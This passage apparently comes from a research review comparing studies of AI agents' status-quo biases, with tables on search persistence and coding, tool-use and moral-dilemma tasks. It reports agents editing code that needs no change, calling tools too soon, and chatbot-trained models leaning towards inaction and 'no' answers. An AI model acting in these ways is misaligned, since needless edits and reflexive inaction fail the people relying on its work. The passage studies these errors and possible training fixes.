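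Agents that search the web can also be biased towards a course they chose themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, collected 245 cases in which a search had returned nothing relevant, so the right move was to search again. They showed each model the same results twice, once as the outcome of its own search and once as information from outside. The first two columns below give the share of these cases in which the model searched again. The last two come from 209 other cases in which the results were promising and the right move was to open a page.

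| Model | Useless results, own search | Useless results, from outside | Promising results, own search | Promising results, from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |

Models were much more likely to carry on with useless results when the search was their own. They were also slightly more likely to open a page when they should, so part of the effect is a general readiness to continue. But when the information came from outside, every model improved more on the useless results than it worsened on the promising ones. Agents therefore seem to judge better when the judgement is separated from their own history, whereas the instruction to hold back in FixedBench barely improved their judgement.

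### Why the findings point in different directions

These agents can seem both too eager and too passive partly because the studies measure different things. "Keeping the status quo" means something different in each task:

| Task | Usual error | What keeping the status quo means | Would a stronger pull towards it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale bug reports (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Edits code that works | Leave the code alone | Yes |
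| Half-fixed bugs (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Leaves faulty code in place | Leave the code alone | No |
| Real bugs (Goel and colleagues) | Adds some unneeded code, roughly as developers do | Leave the rest of the program alone | A little, at the risk of losing needed code |
| Incomplete requests (Shi and colleagues) | Calls a tool too soon | Don't use the tool yet | Yes, if the agent asks instead |
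| Group guessing (Maini and colleagues) | Changes its number too often | Repeat the last number | Up to a point |
| Moral dilemmas (Cheung and colleagues; Lee and colleagues) | Usually recommends inaction | Let events take their course | No |
| Preset options (Cherep and colleagues) | Accepts the default more readily than people do | Take the preset option | Only if the preset option is good |
| Useless search results (Zhang and colleagues) | Carries on with its own search | Continue the present course | No |

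Different meanings of "status quo" lead to different advice for the search agents. When an agent opens another useless page, it does too much by one measure but changes course too little by another, because it was already opening pages. Telling it to do nothing when unsure might help, but telling it to continue its present course would make the problem worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever chose action in both versions of a moral dilemma, but chose inaction in both 18% of the time. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, edited code that needed no edits in 35% of cases. Differences between the two models can't easily explain the whole contrast. The task seems a more likely explanation, because a bug report implies that somebody wants a change, while a question about whether to intervene in a dilemma does not.

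### How well the training explanations hold up

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that coding agents edit too much because most of their reinforcement learning tasks require a change. ETH SRI, the research group behind FixedBench, put this more strongly in an account of an earlier version of the test, arguing that training has rewarded models for producing patches and not for concluding that none is needed. This explanation fits the finding that agents do better when the instructions describe stopping as an acceptable result. But nobody has yet tested it by training two otherwise identical agents, only one of them on tasks where the right answer is to change nothing.

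The evidence on moral advice is more direct. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 that had been trained differently. According to Dolan, the version trained as a chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". The version without that training didn't, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. This makes chatbot training a likely cause, at least for Llama, although the comparison doesn't show which part of it was responsible. Lee and colleagues tested only changes to the prompt.

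The other studies provide less evidence about what causes the errors. Goel and colleagues traced 83% of the unneeded code to the steps in which agents wrote the fix, and almost none to leftover debugging, so deleting debugging code afterwards wouldn't remove much of it. They recommend changes to training but didn't try any. Shi and colleagues tested a mechanism inside the models but didn't establish how training produced it. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether persistence comes from the models' original training data, reinforcement learning or something else, but they showed that training can reduce it. After training on decisions of this kind, a small model rejected useless results 67% of the time when the search was its own and 69% when it wasn't.

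Training can also push an agent too far the other way. Maini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for keeping its number in the guessing game, as long as it gave a sensible reason. The model went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it. Groups often did best with versions from the middle of training, which kept their number only some of the time. The reward didn't depend on whether keeping the number helped the group, so it continued to favour keeping it after that point.
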